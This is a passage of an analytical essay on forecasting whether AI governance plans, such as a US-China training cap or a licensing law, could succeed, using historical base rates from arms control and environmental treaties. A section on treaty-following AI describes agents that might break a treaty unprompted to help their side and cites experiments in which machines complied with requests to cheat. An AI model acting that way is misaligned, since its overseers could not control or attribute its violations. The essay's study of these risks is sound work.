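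The ozone treaty's dates also make the discovery of the ozone hole look more influential than it was. Governments had signed a framework convention two months before scientists published the discovery. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, that convention let the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) begin talks on binding limits. UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* calls the convention the first time nations agreed in principle to tackle a global environmental problem before they felt its effects.

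For chemical weapons, the choice of shock is doubtful. Iraq had been using gas against Iran since 1983, and counting from then would make the interval more than nine years. The end of the Cold War probably did as much as Halabja to finish the talks. An analyst who chooses the shock after seeing the treaty can pick a late event and make the interval look short.

### Did the missile crisis teach restraint?

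In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024), Bidgood found that the Cold War record does not support the belief, held by many people in nuclear policy, that crises frighten leaders into arms control. Some crises preceded agreements and others didn't, depending on what the leaders already believed. Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956, and the Cuban missile crisis gave him an opening to pursue it. In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (2025), Bidgood adds that a president who puts more faith in deterrence might respond to a crisis by building more weapons.

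The Berlin crisis, a year before the missile crisis, was followed by more nuclear testing. Khrushchev threatened war over Berlin in June 1961. That August the Soviet Union announced that it would end a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years, and it carried out 31 tests in three months. The United States resumed atmospheric tests the following April.

Not Even Past, a history site at the University of Texas at Austin, is more hopeful, arguing that the missile crisis created an opportunity and that proposals from the American arms control agency then became the basis of the 1963 treaty. The two accounts mostly agree, because both give much of the credit to things that existed before the crisis. An AI plan's list of conditions should therefore include the views of the leaders in office when the shock comes.

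### Shocks that produced nothing

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a danger plain to governments and the public. Many AI plans count on one. An essay on the history of warning shots compares the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the ozone hole, and Covid, and suggests that international agreements are likelier when five conditions hold:

- A trusted institution with technical expertise already exists.
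- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so the two blocs did not have to argue over who should host the talks. Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, harmed nobody abroad and revealed failures that American regulators could fix alone. It did lead American power companies to set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and that body became the model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl. Covid spread worldwide and a world health body was already in place, but governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

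Four main cases are too few to establish five conditions, and the author calls the result a rough map. The fourth condition also comes close to the truism that governments agree when they want to. The essay is more useful for its examples of failure, which the table of four treaties lacks. The next table combines the essay's cases with other well-known shocks and shows whether, within three years, governments signed or adopted a binding agreement that dealt with the danger and later took effect.

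| Shock | Within three years? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | No | UN talks on control failed |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Yes | Partial test ban |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Changes in national rules |
| Anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant, 1979 | No | Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992 |
| Bhopal chemical leak in India, 1984 | No | Thousands died, all in one country |
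| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Montreal Protocol |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Notification and assistance conventions |
| Halabja, 1988 | No | A US-Soviet deal in 1990 never took effect, and the worldwide ban came in 1993 |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Revised health regulations, 2005 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | A voluntary action plan |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No | Calls for better coordination |
| Covid, 2020 | No | Pandemic agreement adopted in 2025, without the United States |

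Three of the four famous treaties, or 75%, came within three years of the shock. Counted from the twelve shocks instead, the rate is 4 in 12, or 33%. The table counts SARS as a success because the rules governments revised are binding. The essay doesn't, because governments only revised existing rules, and without SARS the rate is 25%. Even that is probably too high, because a full list would include every nuclear near miss that produced no agreement.

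The rate is also lower for agreements that demand more of governments. Of the four successes, only the Montreal Protocol made governments restrict something their own industries were selling, and the chemical companies expected to have substitutes soon. None of the four weapons shocks (1945, 1962, the anthrax leak and Halabja) led within three years to a limit that slowed an arms race.

| What the major powers sign within three years of a serious shock | Record | Range |
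|---|---|---|
| Some binding agreement on the subject | 4 of 12 | 20–45% |
| An agreement restricting something they still want to make or use | 1 of 12 | 3–15% |

The 10% implied by the forum report's guesses falls inside the second range, but the report assumes that both governments are already convinced of the danger, while a shock may leave one or both unmoved. AI also meets the essay's conditions poorly, since it has no equivalent of the IAEA, and after an AI disaster the developer, the user and the victims could argue for years about who was at fault. A plan that relies on a warning shot to produce a halt should therefore use the lower half of the second range.

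## How are the separate rates combined into one estimate?

A treaty signed after a warning shot would still need inspectors, and it would have to last for years. Signing, inspection and durability each have a separate historical rate. To get one estimate for the whole plan, a forecaster has to decide how to treat records that contain no successes, then multiply the rates while adjusting for how each step affects the others.

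### Records with no successes

For high-value technologies other than CFCs, worldwide restraint has lasted ten years in 0 of 5 attempts. The true rate could still be above 0%, since even at a rate of 30%, all five attempts would fail about one time in six.

The two usual corrections are Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys rule. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure, so s successes in n attempts give (s + 1) / (n + 2). For 0 in 5, that is 1/7, or 14%. The Jeffreys rule adds half of each, giving (s + ½) / (n + 1), or about 8% for 0 in 5.

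Each rule follows from a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any cases. Laplace's rule starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, as Kalina (2025) explains in *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis*. The Jeffreys rule puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%.

| Record | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys rule |
|---|---|---|
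| No cases at all | 50% | 50% |
| 0 in 5 | 14% | 8% |
| 0 in 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 5 | 29% | 25% |
| 8 in 20 | 41% | 40% |

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys rule give nearly the same estimate once the record contains a few successes. If it contains none, more failures don't bring the estimates into agreement, because Laplace's approaches twice the Jeffreys estimate as the record grows. If a plan needs two unrelated feats that have each failed in all five past attempts, it looks almost three times as likely to succeed under Laplace's rule as under the Jeffreys rule.

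Kalina advises against the Jeffreys rule when the count is zero, because it can concentrate too much probability at zero. That advice is good when the analyst knows nothing about the data, but both rules start from 50%, which is far too high for a hard political feat. In 1946, the lack of any precedent for the Baruch Plan was no reason to give it a 50% chance.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a Coefficient Giving study of when AI will match human abilities, Davidson avoids the problem by choosing the starting probability from common sense and relevant reference classes. If p is the starting probability and the forecaster gives it the weight of one past success, the estimate after n failures is 1 / (n + 1/p). Five failures lower a starting probability of 10% to 1/15, or about 7%, but barely change one of 2%. Starting from 1 in 7 gives the same 8% as the Jeffreys rule, and 1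 in 7 seems about right for a feat that looked difficult but not absurd.

### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a plan needs four things, with invented chances:

- The United States and China agree to cap training runs (30%).
- Both admit foreign inspectors to their data centres (40%).
- Congress passes a licensing law for AI developers (50%).
- Chipmakers track where their chips go (60%).

If the four steps were independent, the chance of achieving all of them would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.6%. However they are related, the chance can't be above 30%, because a plan can't be more likely than its least likely step. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule.

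The 3.6% is probably too low, because each rate after the first should be the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Two governments that have signed a cap have already accepted most of the political drawbacks, and each will want a way to check on the other. So the chance of inspectors might rise from 40% to 70%, and the chances of the licensing law and the chip tracking might each rise to 80%. The plan's chance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 13%, nearly four times as high.

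Political feats are usually linked in this way because they share causes. Imagine that there is a 30% chance that both governments become seriously frightened of AI. If they do, each of the four feats has an 80% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each feat then has a 31% chance overall, and multiplying the four together gives 0.9%. The correct answer is 12%, because the feats tend to succeed together when the governments are frightened. Someone watching the plan unfold would give the first feat a 31% chance, then raise the chance of the next one after each success, to 64%, 78% and 80%. A thaw between Washington and Beijing, or a president with a large majority in Congress, would also help with several feats at once.

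Links between steps can also lower the estimate. If the American government merged its leading AI companies into one secure project, China might see this as a bid to win the race and refuse to discuss a cap. A plan that needs both the merger and the cap would then have a lower chance than the product of their separate rates.

Conditional rates are better taken from the record than imagined. Four of the ten caps between great powers had on-site inspection, and in three of those four the inspections lasted at least ten years. Multiplying 4/10 by 3/4 gives 3/10, the same as directly counting the caps that met both conditions. Multiplication adds no bias of its own when every rate comes from the cases that passed the previous step. But the cases soon run out, and the three remaining caps are too few to estimate a fifth step.

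### Requirements with a substitute

A plan may need a way to detect cheating, which either inspectors or monitoring devices in the chips could provide. If inspectors have a chance p of working, devices have a chance q, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With 30% for inspectors and 40% for devices, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

If getting inspectors and getting devices are related, the chance of getting at least one is p + (1 − p) × r, where p is the chance of getting inspectors and r is the chance of getting devices after the attempt to get inspectors has failed. A government that has refused inspectors will probably dislike the devices too. If p is 30% and r is 20%, the total is 44%, only slightly above the 40% for devices alone.

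When the same cause affects several steps, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to succeed than if they were independent, and a plan that needs only one of them is less likely to. A backup is therefore most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the method it backs up. Satellites detect less than inspectors do, for example, but they still work when a country refuses to let inspectors in.

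### Agreements that have to last

If an agreement has a 5% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of ending within the decade. Adding 5% ten times gives 50%, which is too high because an agreement can end only once. In general, the chance of ending within t years at a yearly rate of r is 1 − (1 − r)^t. If the plan with the 13% chance also needs its cap to hold for ten years, its chance falls to about 8%.

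The formula assumes a constant annual failure rate, but an AI cap would probably come under more pressure every year. If the rate starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year, the cap has a 51% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting twenty. At a constant 5%, its chance of lasting twenty years would be 36%.

Uncertainty about the rate has the opposite effect. If an agreement's yearly failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the chance of lasting fifty years is 31%, compared with 8% if the rate is known to be 5%. Almost all of that 31% comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%.

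Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula that uses the record directly. If S endings occurred over T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). They wanted to replace Laplace's rule for events spread over time because its answer depends on the unit of time chosen. After a decade without an earthquake, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another such decade if the decade counts as one trial, and 52% if each year does. Their formula gives 50% in either case.

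The three worldwide arms treaties have been in force for a combined 139 years, and none has ended. The raw rate therefore implies that they never will, while Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives such a treaty a 93% chance of surviving ten more years. For the six caps between rivals, with six endings in 109 years, the formula gives a 54% chance and the raw rate gives 57%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula exaggerates the risk when there is good reason to expect an event to take a long time.

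### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each and 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's website also compared Trump with earlier candidates whose campaigns had fizzled, so the forecast had a reference class too.

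An unlikely event doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since 2% chances come up one time in fifty. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives better evidence that Silver's forecast was bad. When Yudkowsky wrote it, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for forecasts like this. People judge a late stage by what they know today, rather than by what they would know if every earlier stage had succeeded. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. They are also reluctant to use probabilities close to 100%, so every stage they add lowers the estimate. If a forecaster splits a 90% step into ten parts, each part needs a probability of about 99%. Giving each part 90% would reduce the whole step to about 35%. Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way.

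The worst example Yudkowsky gave was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death will one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that every figure in his estimate was conditional on the earlier steps going right. He admitted that it is really hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but defended estimating each step separately as a way to think through the steps and avoid the planning fallacy. Businesses use this method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and Kaufman thinks it works much better than guessing the total.

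The website example supports using base rates more than it supports guesswork. A business measures what share of the people who reach each page go on to the next, so its rates are already conditional and come from large numbers of visitors. Kaufman's cryonics figures were judgements, and so were Silver's. A governance plan involves both kinds of rate, because a forecaster can count how many signed treaties include inspections but has to guess how a frightened Congress would behave.

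Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of several premises to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith accepts that this method has biases, but argues that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen, and that a fault in one method doesn't show that another is better. Multiplying doesn't always give a low number. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, multiplied 85%, 95% and 95% to get 77%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%, and thought even 77% was probably too low.

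Direct forecasts have their own bias, which is to overrate scenarios that make a good story. In the early 1980s Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario required the same break plus an invasion. Forecasts of a detailed governance plan are open to the same bias, because the plan is also a story with several parts that must all happen.

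It makes sense to do both and compare the results. Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises, then as a case for optimism, and adjusted the probabilities until the versions agreed. A forecaster can do the same with a governance plan by merging its steps. The 3.6% estimate for the invented plan implies that after a US-China cap, the other three steps would all follow only 12% of the time. If that seems implausibly low, the forecaster has probably used rates that don't account for the cap.

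A count of how often the whole outcome has happened is a better check, where one exists. For example, the corrected success rate for peacetime caps between great powers in the European scorecard was about 8%. If a forecaster multiplies the steps for a similar cap and gets 40%, a step is probably missing, and if the answer is 0.1%, the forecaster has probably counted one difficulty several times. The gap can be large. According to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), Silver later said the starting estimate for Trump should have been 10–12%, five or six times what the stages gave. Wang agreed with Silver that the original forecast had no real statistical model behind it.

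The combined estimate should be a range because each rate is a range. Suppose the chances in the linked version of the plan are 20–40%, 60–80%, 70–90% and 70–90%. Multiplying the low ends gives 6%, and multiplying the high ends gives 26%. If the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel out. Drawing random values from each range many times then gives a narrower result, with 90% of the combined estimates between about 9% and 19%. But if the forecaster chose past cases that all make success look too likely, the errors share a cause, and the wider range is more appropriate.

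### From an estimate to a choice

A plan with a 5% chance of success may still be the best one available. To choose between plans, a forecaster also needs to know how much good each would do if it worked and how much harm it would do if it failed halfway. A plan's expected value is the chance of success times the good, minus the chance of failing halfway times the harm.

Two invented plans can be compared by how many percentage points each takes off the risk of an AI catastrophe. One is a treaty that halts the most advanced AI development worldwide. If it failed halfway, one country would stop while another continued in secret, leaving the less scrupulous government in the lead. The other plan is an American licensing law. It would do less good if it worked, but if it failed halfway, some developers would move to countries with weaker rules, which would do less harm than the treaty's halfway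 failure.

| | Treaty halt | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Record of comparable feats | 0 in 5 | 8 in 20 |
| Chance of success | 8% (Jeffreys) or 14% (Laplace) | About 40% under either rule |
| Reduction in risk if it succeeds | 15 points | 4 points |
| Chance of failing halfway | 20% | 20% |
| Increase in risk if it fails halfway | 3 points | 1 point |
| Expected reduction in risk | 0.7 or 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

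Under the Jeffreys rule the licensing law is twice as good as the treaty, and under Laplace's rule the treaty is slightly better. Five past cases are too few to settle which plan is better. The treaty is better if its chance of success is above roughly 13%, so the most useful research would look for more cases like the five, or for reasons to think that AI is an easier or harder case than those were. Refining the estimate for the licensing law from 40% to 42% would barely change the comparison.

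If Congress were certain to reject the licensing law, the treaty would be worth attempting even at an 8% chance of success, since a gain of 0.7 points is better than none. But at those odds, the attempt would do more harm than good if the chance of failing halfway were above about 42%, which is higher than the table assumes. Planners who defend a long shot by saying there is nothing to lose are assuming that the chance of failing halfway, or the harm from it, is close to zero.

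The 15 points depend on how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much safer a halt would make it, which can't be determined by counting past cases. Two people could therefore accept every historical rate and still rank the plans differently. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be fairly easy to control would assign the halt a much smaller benefit, and might see the loss of useful technology as a harm even if the treaty succeeds.

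Anyone deciding where to put their effort should look at how much it would change the odds. If a year of campaigning would raise the treaty's chance from 8% to 9%, that year is worth 0.15 points. A year spent on the licensing law would have to raise the law's chance by almost four percentage points to be worth as much. The two plans also affect each other, because a country that already licenses its AI developers has the officials and the legal powers to carry out a treaty.

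## Is AI too different from the past for the rates to apply?

The choice between the treaty halt and the licensing law depended on whether the treaty's chance of success was above or below about 13%. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore change which plan looks best, and almost everyone who sees a historical rate applied to AI has a reason to adjust it. They point out that companies make money from AI, that it is partly software, that it might kill everyone, and that nobody has yet seen the worst harm it could do.

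### What people mean by the outside view

People disagree about whether AI's novelty makes past cases useless or indispensable. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes an argument that, because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly surpass human abilities, any attempt to understand such an event must rely on the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought this was backwards, because records of similar events help most when there are plenty of them.

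He had also noticed people using the term for at least eight different practices, including reference-class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, and starting from a hunch about how rare something is. Another was what he called the anti-weirdness heuristic, the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction to be true. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved reference classes, and worried that people were giving the other practices a reputation that only reference-class forecasting had earned.

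Kokotajlo wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and name their method instead. One reviewer, who had often found the distinction between inside and outside views helpful, objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy". The milder advice, to ask what someone means by the term, is hard to fault. Someone who says that on the outside view the US and China will never agree to an AI treaty may have counted past treaties, or may just find the idea far-fetched.

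The same warning applies to anyone who adjusts a base rate. Kokotajlo complained that people who correct for a bias choose the size of the correction by intuition and ignore other biases, including any that point the other way. Basing the size of the correction on a second count is safer, where one exists.

### AI is not a weapon

1. Most limits between rivals covered weapons, which are physical objects with few uses outside war.
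2. AI is a commercial technology with uses across the economy, and a trained model is a file.
3. Therefore the success rates of arms control are too high for AI.

Yudkowsky has pointed out that nuclear bombs would be more like AI if they produced wealth, and more of it the more powerful they were, until at some unpredictable point they set the atmosphere on fire. He would be more hopeful about AI if making it more powerful brought no extra wealth, if it consisted entirely of hardware, and if the dangerous level of power were clearly marked. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that military rivalry and commercial competition both drive AI development, so it would continue if only governments settled their rivalry or only firms agreed to slow down.

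*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is harder to detect than nuclear material, that private firms lead its development, that it changes faster, and that there is no agreement about its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz defends the comparison because researchers mostly use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which approaches failed, and show that governments once seriously discussed radical ideas such as international ownership. This defence is sound, but it does not extend to base rates, because the share of past attempts that succeeded is a good forecast only if the new attempt is about as hard.

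Vaynman and Volpe offer a better reply, noting that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use. States often reached agreements on technologies that were either hard to distinguish from their civilian versions or widely used, but not both. Military nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from civilian nuclear technology, but it has few uses, so inspectors who look closely at it learn little about anything else. Ships and aircraft are widely used, but the military ones are easy to recognise, so states can check them from a distance.

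*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that AI in general has both problems, but argues that the development of superintelligence may have neither. Development would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on a system that does not exist yet. States could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run their military AI, so inspectors would see few other secrets. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) partly supports this. It can be much easier for an observer to tell civilian from military uses at some stages of a model's development than at others, and the breadth of the model's use matters most once it is in service. But the paper finds dual-use problems at every stage.

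*The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges in a footnote that its argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. Superintelligence would also probably grow out of products that millions of people already use, and companies would have to stop improving those products at some hard-to-define point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nuclear inspectors work without seeing much of the valuable research behind the weapons, whereas AI inspectors may need some access to code or models.

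Nobody knows whether governments will treat AI like a weapon or like a high-value civilian technology, so a forecaster can average the base rates for the two. For weapons, rivals agreed on a limit in 4 of 12 serious attempts, and such limits have about a 55% chance of lasting ten years, so the chance of getting a limit that lasts is about 18%. For high-value civilian technologies, the corrected rate at which every capable country held back for ten years was 8%. With equal weights, the average is 13%.

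### Nobody has seen the danger yet

1. Governments limited nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown what they do.
2. A ban on superintelligence has to come before anyone builds one.
3. Therefore the nuclear record makes such a ban look too easy.

Anyone can explain the danger of a nuclear bomb in a sentence, but the danger of superintelligence takes much longer to explain, and AI scientists disagree about it.

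However, arms control was slow to follow Hiroshima. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came 18 years later, and the first cap on American and Soviet missiles came after 27. Governments also sometimes act on dangers that nobody has seen. They spent heavily on fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, and they pay astronomers to track asteroids. But these precautions only cost money, and nobody had to give up a profitable technology or trust a rival to do the same.

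Bans on weapons not yet in wide use are a closer match for AI. Four of these bans have held, all on weapons that armed forces had little use for. None of the five attempts to ban more useful weapons, such as poison gas, has produced a lasting ban, which gives a corrected rate of 8%, compared with 18% for weapons that rivals already had. The comparison is slightly unfair, since people call these five weapons useful partly because armies went on to want them.

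If a plan already lists a warning shot or an alarmed public among its conditions, the forecaster should skip this adjustment, to avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

### Extinction would raise the stakes

1. States make bigger sacrifices when more is at stake.
2. Superintelligence might kill everyone, including the people who built it.
3. Therefore states may do things about AI that they have never done before.

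Nuclear war gives a rough test of the first premise, because leaders have believed for decades that it could destroy their countries. Of the 12 attempts at a limit, six were mainly about nuclear weapons. Two of those six succeeded, as did two of the other six, so the rate is 33% for both groups. Two of the non-nuclear failures, general disarmament and mutual surveillance flights, were partly about nuclear weapons. Counting them as nuclear gives 25% for nuclear attempts and 50% for the rest. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit from higher stakes, but they show no sign of a large one.

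Political science research on threats to all humanity is not encouraging either. Nathan Sears's dissertation examined why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against such threats. According to the summary in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, success or failure depended mainly on whether the great powers were rivals or agreed with each other. That makes the size of the threat secondary. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to have governments treat nuclear weapons or climate change as threats requiring such action has succeeded so far. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that nuclear powers keep their weapons partly to protect a stable sense of their own identity, a motive that a greater danger would not necessarily change.

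Still, who is threatened could matter more than the size of the danger. A nuclear weapon threatens the enemy and may protect its owner through deterrence, but a superintelligence that nobody can control threatens its owner too. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better to race whatever the other did.

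The paper illustrates this with payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make holding back better whatever the rival does.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even poor inspections would be good enough to make holding back the better choice.

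But the paper also gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build one, because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build one. If they thought the chance of losing control was 60%, being more than 40% sure would be enough.

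High stakes therefore make cooperation more likely only to the extent that leaders think their own project is likely to escape their control. Even then, the effect may be limited. Biological weapons can also harm the country that makes them, yet the Soviet Union built them in secret after signing the ban. It is reasonable to use the top of the historical range if both governments fear losing control of their own projects, and to make no upward adjustment otherwise.

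### New ways to keep promises

1. Many limits failed because rivals could not check on each other without exposing secrets, or could not guarantee their own future conduct.
2. AI may solve both problems.
3. Therefore past rates are too low.

Technology has made an agreement possible before, when satellites allowed a cap on missile launchers. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a much more ambitious tool. States would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If two countries had banned cyberattacks on each other's power grids, for instance, each country's agents would refuse an order to carry one out. Inspectors would then have less need to watch what a government does with its agents.

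Such agents might also make promises more credible. A country that is behind in AI may doubt that the leader will still share the profits after the gap has grown. Agents that insist on carrying out the agreement could make it harder for the leader to back out.

However, a government that can train an agent to follow a treaty can also train one to ignore it. Its rival would still have to find out which agents were running, so part of the inspection problem would remain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. No comparable test shows whether an AI system will do harm, and methods for examining the inner workings of models do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Agents that obey a treaty would also do little to stop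 a company from training a more powerful model, unless the agents were doing the research themselves.

AI could just as easily make treaties harder to keep. *Treaty-Following AI* warns about agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. Unlike human officials, they would not refuse orders out of conscience, leak to journalists or fear prosecution, and they might break a treaty without being told to because it helped their side. The other side could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation. The article cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to get them to cheat without asking outright, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did.

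These possibilities could raise or lower the rate, and nobody has counted how earlier tools of this kind turned out, so they justify widening the range without changing its middle. If a reliable tool appears, forecasters should raise the rate then, as would have been right once satellites worked.

### The good years may be over

1. Much of the record of successful arms control comes from a few unusual years at the end of the Cold War.
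2. Those conditions no longer hold.
3. Therefore rates that include those years are too high.

The first premise is largely right. Great powers have agreed on ten caps since 1922, three of them between 1987 and 1991. The last was New START in 2010. Fujimoto and Benz connect its expiry in February 2026 with renewed competition between great powers, and note that the United States expects to face two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China, by 2030. China was not a party to any of the ten caps.

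Sevilla and Erdil's formula can estimate the chance of at least one new cap, on any weapon, in the next ten years.

| Period used | Caps | Chance of a new cap within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1922–2026 | 10 in 105 years | 63% |
| 1992–2026 | 2 in 35 years | 53% |
| 2011–2026 | 0 in 16 years | 38% |

The last row is too pessimistic because its period starts just after a treaty. Using only the period since the Cold War, instead of the whole record, cuts the chance by about a sixth, and the harshest choice of period cuts it by two-fifths. The effect is smaller than many people would guess. Part of it comes from fewer attempts, which matters less for a plan that assumes the talks take place.

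Good relations are not essential either. Nixon signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after announcing the mining of the harbours that supplied the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, forecasters should worry less about how well the leading AI powers get along and ask whether they are about equally vulnerable to each other.

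### Low odds may come true because people believe them

1. A treaty's chance of success depends on how hard people work for it.
2. People work less on projects that they think will fail.
3. Therefore publishing a low rate can cause the failure it predicts.

In a preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a 2021 online conversation, Yudkowsky credits the researcher Andrew Critch with reminding him that gloom about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling. He remains gloomy, but adds that developers who would rather cooperate should try anyway, because even a year's delay would be worth having.

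Suppose a treaty has a 20% chance if thousands of people work for it and a 4% chance if hardly anyone does. If a respected forecaster publishes 20%, people join the effort, and if the forecaster publishes 4%, they stay away. Either forecast would prove accurate, so checking the forecaster's past accuracy would not reveal that publishing 4% had made the treaty less likely.

The solution is to say what level of effort a rate assumes. Rates based on serious negotiations already assume that somebody is trying, so "one in three if both governments negotiate in earnest" is more accurate than "one in three", and less discouraging than a single figure for the whole plan. Even a low figure need not discourage people, since their decision should depend on how much their work would change it. Too much optimism can also do damage if people count on a treaty and neglect the alternatives. These are reasons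 to publish a range for different levels of effort, but not to raise the rate itself.

### Counting each difference once

The table applies the objections to a single feat, a limit between rivals that lasts ten years, which starts at 18%.

| Objection | Effect on the 18% |
|---|---|
| AI is commercial and partly software | Lowers it to 13% |
| Nobody has seen the danger | Lowers it to 8% |
| Conditions have worsened since the Cold War | Lowers it to 11–15% |
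| Extinction is at stake | Raises it, if both governments fear losing control of their own AI |
| AI offers new tools | Widens the range |
| Pessimism is self-fulfilling | Widens the range, unless the forecast states the level of effort |

Applying the three reductions one after another would leave about 3–5%, which is too low because the first two overlap. Civilian technologies and undemonstrated weapons were both hard to restrict largely because people wanted to use them. It is better to treat weapons in service, civilian technologies and undemonstrated weapons as three reference classes, and to apply the reduction for worse conditions only to the first, since that reduction came from the record of arms limits. The three rates are then 11–15%, 8% and 8%, which average about 10%.

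The range around the original 18% was roughly 6–34%. The low end comes from multiplying the low estimates for reaching a limit and for keeping it, and the high end from multiplying the high estimates. Scaling the range down in proportion gives 3–19%, and uncertainty about new tools is a reason to widen it to something like 2–25%, though those last two figures are a judgement. For a plan that assumes both governments fear losing control of their own AI, a forecaster can use the upper half of the range, but then has to multiply by the chance that both come to feel that fear.

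## What do the rates say about plans that need a US-China agreement?

Based on the historical record, rival powers that negotiate seriously have about a 10% chance of reaching a limit on AI that lasts ten years. Two detailed plans depend on such a limit between the United States and China, and both also need provisions that few past treaties contained.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. In the story, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

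*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the sequence. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal that China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI chips. Companies stop all new training during 2029 but keep running existing models. Training resumes in 2030 under shared rules, and companies have to publish almost all of their AI research. Capabilities stop rising in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and the move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

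The table lists the feats that a US-China agreement requires. Each range is conditional on the earlier feats having succeeded, and the first is conditional on some AI incident having seriously alarmed both governments.

| Feat | Record | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a binding limit by the end of 2029 | 1 of 12 shocks led to a comparable agreement within three years | 3–15% |
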